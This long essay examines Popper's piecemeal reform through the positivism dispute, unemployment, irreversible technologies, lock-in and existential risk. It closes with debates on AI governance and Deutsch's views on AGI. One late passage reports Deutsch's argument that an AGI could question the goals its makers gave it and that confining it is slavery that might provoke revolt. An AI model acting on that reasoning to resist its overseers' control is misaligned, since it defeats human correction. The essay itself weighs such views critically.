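Popper used "positivism" to mean the view that knowledge rests on what people can observe with their senses. He had attacked this view in his first book, in 1934. He thought people mistook him for a positivist because the book appeared in a series edited by members of the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers who did hold such views. Habermas used the word more broadly, for anyone who treats science as the only rational kind of knowledge. Popper rejected this description too, and he had always defended speculation that no experiment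 could test.

*Positivism* could also mean accepting whatever exists as right, which Popper himself had accused Hegel of doing. *The Critique of Social Reason in the Popper-Adorno Debate* (2023) reports research by Marius Strubenhoff on how this charge arose. The critics' real target was some German sociologists who for years had treated certain facts about people as fixed and helped administrators work within them. The organisers had expected Popper to speak for this group, but he did not share its outlook.

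Popper's critics were wrong to call him a positivist, but they raised a serious objection. They argued that anyone who tests reforms one at a time ends up accepting the existing social order.

### How the whole gets into each part

Adorno argued that society as a whole shapes every institution within it. A job centre, for example, has clients because firms hire and dismiss people according to what is profitable. A researcher can test whether coaching helps those clients find jobs. But her trial can't show whether they would need coaching in a society that organised work differently, because everyone in the trial lives in this one. Her result may be correct, but she has treated the possible source of their unemployment as a fixed condition of the experiment.

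Adorno admitted that probably no experiment could prove that each social fact depends on society as a whole, since nobody can fit a whole society into an experiment. He still thought this dependence was more certain than any particular finding.

Adorno's method was to compare a society with what it claims to be. A liberal society promises freedom and equality, but some of its members have far more power than others. Adorno thought that a sociologist who notices this has found a contradiction in the society itself, which she can't remove by defining her terms more carefully. Popper makes nearly the same point with his example of the starving man who "freely" accepts servitude. Neither argument depends on a blueprint for an ideal society.

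The study of French jobseekers partly supports Adorno, since some of them lost out because of how the local labour market worked, not through any fault of the agency. But by varying how much help each area received, the researchers were able to test part of the background, although they could not vary who owned the firms.

### Knowledge that serves any master

Habermas made a different objection in his 1963 essay, which Adorno and colleagues reprint. He argued that social science of Popper's kind produces predictions about the effects of particular measures. Officials can use these predictions to choose the means to an end, but not to find out whether the end is worth pursuing. Habermas thought that Popper's account reduced the choice of ends to a decision that nobody can justify by reason. A sociologist might discover what makes workers less likely to strike, but she would have no scientific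 grounds for objecting if an employer used her findings to keep wages low.

He added, following the Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal, that people can rarely separate means from ends in social life. An engineer choosing between steel and concrete doesn't have to consider the materials' interests, because they have none. But suppose a government tries to reduce unemployment by cutting benefits. More people may take jobs, but only because the cut has made them poorer, and most of them wanted a job in order to escape poverty. An expert who calls the cut an effective means has already made a judgement about what matters.

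Habermas also used Popper's comparison between scientists and a jury against Popper. Jurors can reach a verdict because they already understand what a trial is for. Scientists, he argued, can agree on whether a test has succeeded because they share an interest in controlling nature, an interest that has hardly changed through history. People have no such common interest in controlling society, because some of them would be the ones controlled.

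Habermas was right that somebody's interests decide what gets tested, so it is reasonable to worry that the results will serve those in control. The trials of the probation scheme HOPE, for example, counted failed drug tests, arrests and days in jail, which are mostly what a court wants to know. But the same method would have allowed researchers to ask people on probation what they wanted and measure that as well. Social research can also be useful to people who are not in control, as when a trade union reads a sociologist's findings on strikes.

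### What would count against a claim about the whole

Albert mainly asked how anyone could find out that a claim about the whole of society was false. Habermas had written of historical laws that apply to one unique process of development. Albert asked how a statement about a single process could be a law at all, and how anyone would test it. He suspected that Adorno's talk of totality meant only that everything is somehow connected with everything else. If his opponents meant more than this, he saw no reason why they could not turn it into theories that experience might contradict.

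Albert also thought their method was less radical than it looked. Habermas wanted social theory to begin with how people already understand their lives. Albert replied that this understanding contains inherited mistakes, and that a new idea that contradicts it deserves to be tested on equal terms.

Popper was ruder. He translated a passage by Adorno that Habermas had quoted into plain language and got sentences such as "Society consists of social relationships". He said he was calling the passage trivial, not mistaken.

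But Popper conceded too much here. In his own translation, the passage also says that nobody can understand any social relation without the totality of all the others. He should have called this false, because if it were literally true, nobody could understand what a single reform had done, and piecemeal engineering would be impossible.

Albert gave his fullest answer about ends in his *Treatise on Critical Reason* (1968). He accepted that nobody can deduce an end from facts, but he thought facts could still count against one, through a principle such as "ought implies can". If economists discover that a country cannot have two things at once, a party that promises both has to give up one of them or find a new way to combine them. This makes it possible to criticize ends, though it helps less in choosing between two achievable ends. Albert would have replied that scientists cannot prove their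 theories either, and that comparing the alternatives is the most anyone can do.

Popper answered the charge that he defended the existing order by saying that he favoured revolutions in thought. Animals usually die of a bad mistake, whereas people can write their ideas down, criticise them and discard the ones that fail. A physicist can overthrow a theory without hurting anybody, but people who overthrow a government can't be sure they won't hurt anyone. Popper also observed that most revolutions, if not all, had produced societies very different from the ones their supporters wanted. He therefore wanted people to criticise society boldly but change it cautiously.

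A Popperian may therefore question private property, wage labour or anything else. Most reforms that have been evaluated have disappointed their supporters, so revolutions are not alone in missing their aims. Popper's argument is stronger on the damage done by failure, since a failed revolution usually does far more harm than a failed small reform, such as a training course. His critics could still ask what use it is to criticise society as a whole if people may change only parts of it.

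### Marcuse and the limits of reform

Herbert Marcuse, who had wondered whom Popper's attack on historical laws was aimed at, took up this question in 1971. Bavarian television interviewed the two men separately and broadcast the interviews together, and they later appeared as a short book, *Revolution or Reform?*

Marcuse said that rich countries already had the means to abolish poverty and most unpleasant work, but used them for waste and weapons. He wanted people to try any reform that might relieve misery, but expected that reforms would sooner or later threaten profits, which a capitalist society could not allow without ceasing to be capitalist. Popper answered that Western democracies, for all their faults, were the best societies so far because they were the most open to reform. He feared that revolutionaries would destroy the institutions that allow people to get rid of bad rulers.

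Popper and Marcuse were partly talking about different things. Popper was defending democracy, and Marcuse was attacking an economic system that he thought democracy had failed to control. Marcuse's claim that reform has a limit is easier to test than Adorno's claims about society as a whole, because it implies that reforms which seriously threaten profits will fail or be reversed.

### Is unemployment a systemic ill?

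Unemployment is a good case for comparing the two sides, because Popper thought governments could fight it directly and Marxists have often thought that capitalism requires it.

The simplest version of the Marxist claim is that capitalist countries cannot keep unemployment low for long. When Popper and Adorno met in Tübingen, less than 1 per cent of West German workers were unemployed. In Britain, about 10 per cent or more of insured workers were unemployed in almost every year between the wars, but for two decades after 1945 unemployment was usually around 2 per cent. Most people in both countries still worked for private firms. The claim is therefore false unless "for long" means more than twenty years.

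The Polish economist Michał Kalecki made a better version of this argument. In 1943 he accepted that governments could create full employment by spending more, but predicted that business leaders would oppose keeping it permanently. Workers who can easily find another job are less afraid of dismissal, so employers have less power over them. By the early 1980s British unemployment had passed 10 per cent, under a government that wanted to bring down inflation and weaken the trade unions. This fits Kalecki's prediction, but also the simpler explanation that voters were tired of inflation. The two explanations are hard to separate because unions were strong while prices were rising.

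Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz, who were not Marxists, later worked out why a market economy might always have some unemployment. In their 1984 model, employers can't watch everybody all the time. If workers dismissed for idling could immediately find equally good jobs, the threat of dismissal wouldn't deter them. Each firm therefore pays a little more than its rivals to make its jobs worth keeping. When all firms do this, wages rise until hiring everyone is no longer profitable, and some people stay out of work. No single employer causes this or could stop it, as one would expect of a systemic ill.

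Comparing economic systems also gives the Marxists some support. The Soviet government announced in 1930 that it had abolished unemployment, and its factories did keep many more workers than they needed. Large-scale open unemployment seems to require employers who are free to dismiss workers and have a reason to.

However, unemployment varies enormously between capitalist economies, and particular institutions explain much of the variation. In the early 1930s most of these economies still tied their currencies to gold, which prevented their central banks from lending more freely in the slump. Barry Eichengreen and Jeffrey Sachs compared ten European countries in 1985 and found that those that abandoned gold early recovered sooner. Britain left in 1931, while France stayed on gold until 1936 and its industry remained depressed. Leaving gold changed only one institution, and it put many people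 back to work.

So the economic system may explain why there is always some unemployment, while institutions that people can change have much to do with whether the rate is 2 per cent or 20. In that case a sequence of reforms can remove most of the harm, especially if insurance supports those still out of work. But the reforms may not last. Sweden kept unemployment low for decades by retraining workers and helping them move to where the jobs were, but then a financial crisis pushed the rate above 8 per cent in 1993. If Kalecki was right, there is also constant pressure to let unemployment return, which each generation has to resist.

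These results suggest how to recognise a systemic ill without claiming to understand the whole of society. It comes back after people reform the institutions that seemed responsible, or moves from one group to another, as it did among the French jobseekers. It appears in countries that have different institutions but share some deeper feature, and someone can explain how that feature produces it. Each of these signs can be tested in the way Albert asked for, though none of them shows that only a revolution would help.

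### Reforms that shift power

In *Strategy for Labor* (1964), the left-wing French writer André Gorz tried to combine small steps with large aims. He distinguished ordinary reforms, which are limited to what the present system can accommodate, from "non-reformist reforms", which are based on what people need and give them new power to demand more. In his housing example, a government that pays private builders to put up homes leaves the land market as it was. If it takes over the land and builds the homes itself, it provides housing and also weakens the landowners who might oppose its next measure.

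The American sociologist Erik Olin Wright looked for institutions that already worked on different principles, which he called "real utopias". His examples in *Envisioning Real Utopias* (2010) included worker-owned firms and the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre, where residents' assemblies helped decide how the city spent its investment budget. He doubted that a democracy could make a sudden break with capitalism, because most people would probably be worse off for some years and would vote the government out. He hoped that many smaller changes would gradually reduce the power of private capital.

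Popper could have accepted most of Wright's programme, because people can visit a worker-owned firm, count its losses and interview anyone who has left. Gorz is harder to reconcile with Popper. Gorz judged a reform partly by whether it led towards socialism, and Popper doubted that anyone could know in advance where a series of reforms would lead.

Sweden tried something close to a non-reformist reform. In 1975 the trade union economist Rudolf Meidner proposed that large companies should issue new shares every year, worth a fifth of their profits, to funds that the unions would control. If a company earned 10 per cent a year on its capital, the new shares would amount to 2 per cent of the existing ones. The other owners' part of the company after *t* years would then be:

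other owners' part = 1 / 1.02^*t*

The existing owners' share would fall to half after about 35 years, or after about 18 at a profit rate of 20 per cent. Each year's step would have changed little, but together they would have transferred most of Swedish big business to the unions.

Business leaders campaigned fiercely against the plan, and tens of thousands marched against it in Stockholm in October 1983. Parliament passed a much weaker version that December, and a centre-right government elected in 1991 closed the funds. Marcuse would have seen this as the limit he had predicted, since the owners had defeated a reform that threatened them. But opinion polls suggested that most voters disliked the plan too, so Popper could have called it an ordinary case of a democracy rejecting a proposal. To decide between these interpretations, one would have to know how many voters had their own objections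 and how many had been frightened by an expensive campaign.

The Swedish funds also illustrate the main disagreement between Gorz and Popper, which is whether reforms should be easy to reverse. Gorz wanted reforms that would make it harder for the old owners to recover their power, and by that standard the funds failed because the next government could abolish them so easily. Popper would have considered the ease of abolishing them their best feature.

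## Errors that cannot be undone: reversibility and entrenchment

Popper expected small reforms to be fairly easy to undo, as Sweden's union funds were. Some have proved much harder to reverse. In 1935 the Queensland sugar industry's researchers released about 2,400 cane toads to eat the beetles that were ruining the crop. The toads did little to control the beetles, but they bred, spread across northern Australia and poisoned native animals that tried to eat them. Nobody has found a way to get rid of the toads.

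The release met most of Popper's conditions for a piecemeal reform. It was a single measure against a concrete evil, and farmers could soon see that it had failed. But the toads kept breeding after the failure was known, so the release, like the dam that floods a valley, was hard to revise despite its narrow scope.

### Trials that leave traces

In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), the design theorist Horst Rittel and the city planner Melvin Webber argued that planners have no opportunity to learn by trial and error, because every attempt has lasting consequences. A mathematician can give up one approach to a problem and try another without harming anybody. But if a city builds a motorway to see how it works, families will have lost their homes, firms will have moved to be near the new road, and the money will have been spent before the city knows the results.

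Rittel and Webber's "Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning" (1973) uses Popper to contrast planning with science. Scientists do not blame a colleague whose hypothesis turns out to be false, which is partly why they can propose bold ones. Planners have no such immunity, because other people have to live with the results when a plan fails.

Rittel and Webber were right that a failed policy can do lasting harm, but they went too far in denying that planners can learn by trial and error. From 1961 many British schools taught children to read with a special alphabet of 44 letters, one for each sound, and moved them to ordinary spelling a few years later. Most schools had given it up by the end of the 1970s. Some former pupils still blame it for their bad spelling, and whether or not they are right, they can't repeat their first years at school. But later children learned the ordinary alphabet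 from the start. A society can learn from a mistake as long as it can stop repeating it, even if it can't repair the harm to the people first affected. Popper's talk of easy readjustment obscures how much those people may lose.

Another of their arguments, that a small improvement can make a larger one harder to achieve, is more awkward for Popper. An office that computerises its procedures may become cheaper to run but much harder to reorganise, because the software fits the old organisation. Anyone who evaluated the software would still call it a success, and people will be less willing to change it the better it works.

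### Too early to know, too late to change

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a related problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can easily change it, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that control has become "costly and slow". *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 a government could have changed the design and use of cars with little trouble, but nobody could have foreseen what cars would do to the air or to social life. Today those effects are obvious, but changing cars would mean changing much else.

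Collingridge called this growing dependence entrenchment. It is partly technical, since one technology comes to rely on another, and partly political. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, points out that groups with an interest in keeping a technology form around it and obstruct later efforts to control it.

Lead in petrol shows both parts. Engineers at General Motors discovered in 1921 that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, and leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. In 1924 several workers who made the compound died of lead poisoning, and some doctors warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public. But for decades the leading authority on the subject was Robert Kehoe, whose research the industry paid for. Genus and Stirling report in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that his findings set a mistaken threshold for safe exposure,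 and that Collingridge's critique of expertise covered this "Kehoe problem", in which a few experts dominate a field. The United States began to reduce the lead in petrol in the 1970s, after refineries and engines had been built around leaded petrol. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

So people did reverse the mistake, but it took about a century, and the damage that lead does to young children's brains is largely permanent. The case also suggests that Collingridge drew his dilemma too sharply, because in 1925 people had reason to worry but could not be sure. Croy argues more generally that most technologies fall between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. The effects of the electric car, for instance, were far easier to forecast in 1990 than those of the petrol car were in 1908.

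### Choices that are cheap to abandon

Collingridge was a fallibilist who took much of his approach from Popper. He thought it hopeless to try to predict a new technology's effects well enough to justify a decision in advance, and advised people to make decisions that are easy to correct. He considered a decision easy to correct if people could discover and fix a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake did little damage in the meantime.

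Suppose a country expects to need much more electricity. It can build one huge power station in ten years, or a series of small ones that take two years each. If demand stops growing in the third year, the country with small stations can finish its second one and stop. The country that chose the huge station has only a partly built one that produces no electricity. A large station may produce cheaper power if the forecast is right, so a country that builds small ones may give up that saving to be able to change course. Collingridge found similar problems in high-rise housing, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle, which all took years to build, cost a great deal before they produced anything and depended on specialised infrastructure.

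Collingridge also noticed that big projects can hide the evidence against them. Planners who fear a shortage of electricity assume that demand will grow fast and build for it. Power is then plentiful, consumers use more of it, and the high forecast looks right. He called this the hedging circle. The same thing happened with the bank whose high interest rate caused many of the defaults the bank had predicted.

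Laws can also be easy or hard to correct. In 1965 the British Parliament abolished hanging for murder for a trial period of five years, after which the old law would have returned unless both Houses voted otherwise. They voted in December 1969 to make abolition permanent. A wrongful hanging was much harder to correct. The state hanged Timothy Evans in 1950 for murdering his baby daughter, learned three years later that another man in the house was a serial killer, and pardoned Evans in 1966.

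Croy's main objection is that flexibility costs money, and that Collingridge gave no way to decide how much to buy. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring it either. I think this is half right. Officials know before they start building a dam that it will take ten years and that they can't get the concrete back, so they can often tell which of two projects would be easier to abandon. But to decide how much extra to pay for the easier one, they need some idea of how bad the mistakes could be, and that takes the kind of forecast Collingridge distrusted. Croy's more modest advice is to make sure that some of the options under development are easy to correct.

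Genus and Stirling see a tension between Collingridge's advice to avoid any decision that people can't take in small steps and problems such as climate change, which may call for large, urgent decisions. They note that small steps can add up, but accept that the tension remains. Solar panels meet Collingridge's criteria well because a town can add them one roof at a time, but the long power lines that link distant solar farms to cities don't.

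### How sensible choices lock in a worse option

Entrenchment can result from choices that are all reasonable, even without a powerful industry or a careless planner. The economist Brian Arthur showed this in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). His model depends on increasing returns, meaning that a technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it, for example because its makers learn from experience.

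Suppose that clinics buy one of two record systems, A or B, one clinic at a time and in random order. Half are in cities, where A suits them better at first, and half are in the country, where B does. Each clinic keeps the version it buys. If *a* clinics already have A and *b* already have B, the next one gets these benefits:

city clinic: 10 + *a* from A, or 8 + 2*b* from B

country clinic: 8 + *a* from A, or 10 + 2*b* from B

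B improves twice as fast as A with each sale. But by chance the first three buyers are all in cities, which happens one time in eight.

| Buyer | Benefit from A | Benefit from B | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. City | 10 | 8 | A |
| 2. City | 11 | 8 | A |
| 3. City | 12 | 8 | A |
| 4. Country | 11 | 10 | A |
| 5. Country | 12 | 10 | A |
| 6. City | 15 | 8 | A |

After the third sale, even country clinics prefer A, and each sale widens the gap, so nobody will ever buy B. The tenth clinic gets 19 if it is in a city and 17 if it is in the country. If the first nine had all bought B, the tenth would have got 26 or 28. If the first two buyers had been country clinics, everyone after them would have chosen B.

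A ministry that evaluated each purchase would find nothing wrong, because every clinic chose the better system available and the benefits kept rising. The loss is invisible as well as hard to reverse, since B's advantage would have shown only if clinics had used it. The grant needed to correct it also grows quickly. A grant of slightly more than 1 would have persuaded the fourth clinic to buy B, but the tenth would need more than 7 if it were rural or more than 11 if it were in a city. Arthur concluded that small subsidies can't rescue a technology that has fallen far behind, while large ones may drive out its rival.

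Economists disagree about how often this happens. Arthur's best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard. Its inventor arranged it in 1873 to stop the typing bars from jamming, and it survived although a later keyboard was reportedly 35 per cent faster. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that the evidence for the faster keyboard was weak and came partly from its own inventor. In a later paper, *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, they ask whether economies make errors of this kind that are "remediable". This is the right question for a reformer, because if nobody could have known at the fourth sale that B would improve faster, the clinics were unlucky and no method of correcting mistakes would have saved them.

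People can also escape from lock-in. Arthur introduces his model with an island whose drivers all end up on one side of the road, a habit that no driver can safely break alone. Sweden drove on the left while its neighbours drove on the right, and in a 1955 referendum more than four in five voters wanted to keep it that way. Parliament later decided to switch. The change could not be tested on some of the drivers first, so the whole country changed sides at once in September 1967.

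Britain, by contrast, abolished an entrenched tax relief gradually. For decades people with mortgages had paid less tax, and buyers counted on this when deciding how much to borrow. Governments stopped raising the limit on the relief after 1983, let inflation reduce its value, cut the rate several times in the 1990s and ended it in 2000. Each step was small enough for homeowners to bear. Popper's method can therefore work on an entrenched policy, though it may take nearly twenty years. Where everybody has to change at the same time, as on the roads, a government needs one carefully prepared step.

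### What it is worth to wait

When a decision is hard to reverse, a government may do better to put it off until it knows more. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out in 1974 what such a delay can be worth. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains their reasoning with the example of a government deciding whether to preserve a forest or turn it into farmland.

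Say the dam would bring benefits of £50 million in the first decade and £60 million in the second, or £110 million in all. The untouched valley is worth £20 million in the first decade. In the second it will be worth £140 million if a rare plant that grows there turns out to have medical uses, and £20 million if not. The chances are even, so preserving the valley for good is worth on average:

20 + ½ × 140 + ½ × 20 = 100

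If the government must decide now, it should build. But suppose that botanists will have finished studying the plant in ten years. The government can then keep the valley if the plant is valuable and build the dam if it isn't:

20 + ½ × 140 + ½ × 60 = 120

Waiting is worth £10 million more than building at once, the better of the two immediate choices. Economists call this difference the quasi-option value. It exists because the government can still build the reservoir later but can't restore the original valley once it has been flooded.

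As with gradual reform, what the government learns has to be worth the delay. Here waiting costs £30 million in the first decade, the difference between the dam's £50 million and the valley's £20 million. In return the government avoids destroying something worth £80 million more than the dam, if the plant proves valuable. If *p* is the chance of that, it should wait only when:

*p* × 80 > 30

The chance must therefore be more than three in eight. If it were one in four, the government should build now, even though it might later regret doing so. The OECD also describes a study of forests in Costa Rica, in which this value mattered less than ordinary questions such as how much weight to give to benefits for the rest of the world.

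The argument also depends on where the knowledge comes from. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stresses that Arrow and Fisher assumed that information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. The botanists can study the plant without a dam. But if the main uncertainty were how fast the reservoir would fill with silt, the government might learn very little from waiting ten years and would learn more from building a small dam on a side stream.

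Waiting can also have irreversible effects. If a government delays closing its borders at the start of an epidemic, the virus can spread in the meantime, and closing them later won't undo that. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, use this comparison to argue for early rules on AI. They think that by the time people properly understand what AI systems can do, it may be too late to intervene effectively, so the case for strong measures can weaken as the evidence improves. They also want the rules to be easy to revise. This is sensible, because an early rule based on little evidence will probably contain mistakes, and companies and officials can become attached to a bad rule as easily as to a bad technology.

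### When the first error would be the last

The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied the argument about irreversible errors to the most extreme case in *Existential Risks* (2002). He defined an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth, or to damage its potential permanently and drastically. He argued that people can't manage such risks by trial and error, because either nobody would be left to learn from the error or the survivors could never recover, so they have to foresee the disaster and act before it happens.

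A long run of successes doesn't help much either. Suppose each use of some technology has a one in a thousand chance of ending civilisation. The chance of getting through 100 uses is 0.999^100, or about 90 per cent, so the most likely result is a perfect safety record, which people would naturally take as evidence that they could carry on. But 100 successes in a row would be unsurprising even if the risk were one in a hundred.

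Popper's wider philosophy offers a partial answer, since people can test a theory about a danger without exposing themselves to it. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Others used results from small, safe experiments to calculate that it could not. But calculations can be wrong. In 1954, American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would hardly react. They survived that mistake and corrected it, but a similar mistake in the earlier calculation could have killed everyone, leaving nobody to correct it.

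The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky had already written the best reply to this kind of caution in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He was answering people who wanted proof that a new technology was harmless before anyone could use it, an approach he called "trial without error" and thought would make the world more dangerous. He argued that the same things usually bring both safety and danger, and that people learn to get more of one and less of the other mainly by using them. Banning a new drug prevents the harm it would have done, but it also allows the deaths the drug would have prevented, which nobody counts. He wanted many small trials, so that errors would be small too, and a society rich and flexible enough to recover from the errors it had not expected.

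The history of the polio vaccine supports him. In April 1955, just after a trial showed that the Salk vaccine worked, one manufacturer sold batches that still contained live virus. About 200 people were left partly paralysed and ten died. Doctors noticed within two weeks, and the manufacturer withdrew its vaccine. The government briefly halted the whole programme, introduced stricter tests and then let vaccination resume. The United States had about 29,000 cases of polio in 1955 and fewer than 1,000 in 1962. A rule against any vaccine that might cause polio would have protected those 200 people, but many thousands of others would have caught the disease.

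Wildavsky's argument doesn't refute Bostrom's, because it assumes that somebody survives each error and can learn from it. The harder cases are technologies for which nobody can confidently say whether an error would be survivable. If people treat all of these as possible catastrophes, they will lose many beneficial technologies, such as vaccines. But if they wait for an accident to show which ones are dangerous, nobody may be left to use the lesson. They can still look for trials that reveal something about the danger without risking the worst outcome, as the physicists did with their small experiments.

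### A race against entrenchment

Popper's method can handle errors that a society survives, that somebody notices, and that people have not yet come to depend on. The contaminated vaccine met all three conditions. People came to depend on leaded petrol faster than evidence of its harm accumulated. The cane toads were noticeable and survivable, but almost from the start nobody could control them.

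The last two conditions depend on each other, because noticing a mistake and acting on it both take time, during which people usually come to rely on whatever was introduced. The mistake becomes harder to correct if this reliance grows faster than people notice and respond. A mistake that takes twenty years to show is still easy to correct if hardly anyone has built on it by then, while one that shows after two years may already be too entrenched to remove.

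Governments can speed up the discovery of errors by paying for independent research, which would have ended the use of leaded petrol sooner. They can also slow entrenchment by giving a law an expiry date or keeping a rival technology in use. But these precautions cost money every year, and someone has to persuade voters to pay for them before any harm is apparent.

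## Fallibilist optimism about AI and what it assumes

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a pioneer of quantum computing, is probably the best-known follower of Popper to write about artificial intelligence, and he offers the boldest reasons for expecting people to cope with it. He thinks precaution can be dangerous, because a society that slows down to be safe may never gain the knowledge it needs to survive.

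### Soluble problems

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch argues that insufficient knowledge causes all evils. He reasons that people could make any change that no law of nature forbids, such as curing a disease, if they knew how. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, an essay on the book, stresses his caveat that people can solve their problems but nothing guarantees that they will. Deutsch repeats the caveat in Nautilus' *David Deutsch Explains Why It's Good To Be Wrong* (2015), but he still finds fallibilism optimistic, because nobody can be wrong unless there is a truth to find.

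Deutsch's argument against precaution follows from this. Every society faces dangers it doesn't yet know about and will need new knowledge to survive them. A rule against anything not known to be safe slows the growth of knowledge, so people are left more exposed to those dangers. He thinks most civilisations that collapsed could have survived if they had known slightly more about farming, hygiene or defence.

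He is right that delay can do harm, as Wildavsky was about new drugs, but whether waiting is worthwhile depends on the size of the risks. Suppose a new AI system would prevent a catastrophe that otherwise has a one in a thousand chance of happening each year. Releasing the system now carries a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and ten years of research would reduce this to 3 per cent. Waiting then adds about 1 percentage point of risk and removes 2, so it is worthwhile. If the research would reduce the risk only to 4.5 per cent, waiting would remove just half a point and would be a mistake.

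Deutsch would reject these figures, because he thinks nobody can forecast anything that depends on future discoveries. In *Against Bayesianism*, he told Walker that nobody in 1900 could have predicted nuclear power. Even someone who had somehow learned of it might have concluded that there would be no global warming, because they could not have foreseen the movement against nuclear energy. This is Popper's argument against historicism, and it is a good reason to distrust confident prophecies of doom. But by the same argument, nobody can know that people will discover the remedy before the harm is done. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* remarks that Deutsch seems to raise the point most forcefully against pessimists. In the same book, he predicts that people will cure illness and old age within a few lifetimes.

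A soluble problem can also stay unsolved because nobody will pay for the solution. In *The Infinite Optimism of David Deutsch*, Horgan (2025) thinks, for example, that physics has stalled partly because taxpayers and politicians are reluctant to fund larger accelerators.

### An AI that listens to reason

Deutsch expects that people will one day build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a program that can think about anything a human can. He holds that anything able to create new explanations is a person, so an AGI would be one too. It could question whatever goal its makers gave it, just as people question what their parents taught them. He thinks that confining it would be a form of slavery and might provoke the revolt its makers feared. He also argues that moral and technical progress both come from guessing and criticism, so he expects a being that is good at one to be capable of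 the other. Audible's *David Deutsch on AGI, Alignment and Existential Risk* summarises his conclusion as the belief that AGIs will pose no greater risk than humans.

Humans pose a considerable risk, however, and persuading them is slow. Deutsch told Walker that people hardly ever change their minds during a debate. His example of progress was the growing number of people willing to live next door to someone of another race, a change that took about a generation. If an AGI began with a harmful idea and could act on it quickly, its critics might not have that long to persuade it.

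Programs are also easy to copy. When the interviewer in Sana Labs' *David Deutsch* imagined a billion AGIs all wanting the same job, Deutsch replied that this could not happen, because people are valuable for their differences. That may be a good reason to want AGIs that differ, but it doesn't guarantee that companies will make them that way.

### What the mathematics of 2026 shows

Deutsch does not think today's AI systems are close to being persons. They are mostly large language models, which learn patterns from enormous amounts of text, and he believes an AGI would require a new philosophical theory of how minds create explanations. In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he says that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations". In 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked him about a future model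 that worked out a theory of quantum gravity and could explain why it had chosen the problem. Deutsch agreed that this would convince him.

Since then AI systems have moved some way in that direction. In 2026 OpenAI announced results on long-standing open problems in geometry, cryptography and the theory of computation. In October it published 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that the manuscripts include work on the Riemann zeta function and a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, both of which mathematicians have struggled with for generations.

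Many of the manuscripts include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Such a check is very strong evidence that the conclusion follows, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended problem. OpenAI has warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, so those are unconfirmed until specialists check them.

If even a few dozen of the new proofs are correct, these systems do more than rearrange what people have already written. Deutsch can answer that mathematicians posed the problems, and that a proof can establish a theorem without explaining why it is true. But a company could also train a system to propose problems, and Deutsch would then have to say how to tell a program that chooses its motivations from one that only appears to. He took the kind of risk that Popper admired in Einstein when he accepted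 Altman's test, and a future model may well force him to concede.

His distinction matters less for safety than he suggests. If present systems are not persons, nobody can expect them to be persuaded by reasons, so his most reassuring argument doesn't apply to them. They can still do damage without creating explanations.

### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a hopeful conclusion without relying on Deutsch's philosophy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity. Factories took decades to benefit from electric motors because owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They cite a sepsis-prediction program, used by many American hospitals, that turned out to miss two thirds of cases.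 Failures like this make hospitals more careful about the next program.

They therefore advise governments to invest in resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, rather than try to keep powerful AI in a few hands. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no way to distinguish a salesman from a fraudster, so they prefer to improve the filters that catch fraudulent emails. They take inequality and other social harms seriously but regard a catastrophic loss of control as speculative.

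Their case depends on an estimate of speed, which evidence could overturn. The blogger Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputed the estimate in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). They pointed out that many professionals had started using chatbots without waiting for their institutions' approval. They also argued that AI could speed up AI research inside the companies that build it, where slow adoption by hospitals and factories would make no difference.

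### Learning by release

AI companies have their own argument for releasing models gradually, which they call iterative deployment. *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), which Altman wrote for OpenAI, argues that a series of slightly better models lets the public see what is coming, gives governments time to write rules, and helps the company discover kinds of misuse it had not imagined. If a company instead worked in secret for ten years and then released something extremely powerful, society would have to adapt all at once. Iterative deployment is very close to Popper's piecemeal method, with each model as a trial.

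Scott Alexander objected in 2023 that every popular release also attracts money and competitors, so the releases may use up the time they were supposed to provide. Miles Brundage, who used to lead OpenAI's policy research, worried in 2025 that the company was beginning to treat concerns as alarmist unless somebody had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and that without it the company would keep releasing models. OpenAI has since made a firmer promise to slow or stop developing or deploying any system that it cannot sufficiently safeguard, though it remains the judge of what is sufficient.

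### Soluble, and solved in time

Deutsch's claim that every problem is soluble does not depend on any of the six assumptions behind piecemeal reform. The claim would hold for a society that never noticed its worst problem, or whose rulers ignored every warning, because somebody with the right knowledge could still have solved the problem. It would hold even for a society that had just destroyed itself, so it does not answer Bostrom's warning about errors that leave nobody to learn from them.

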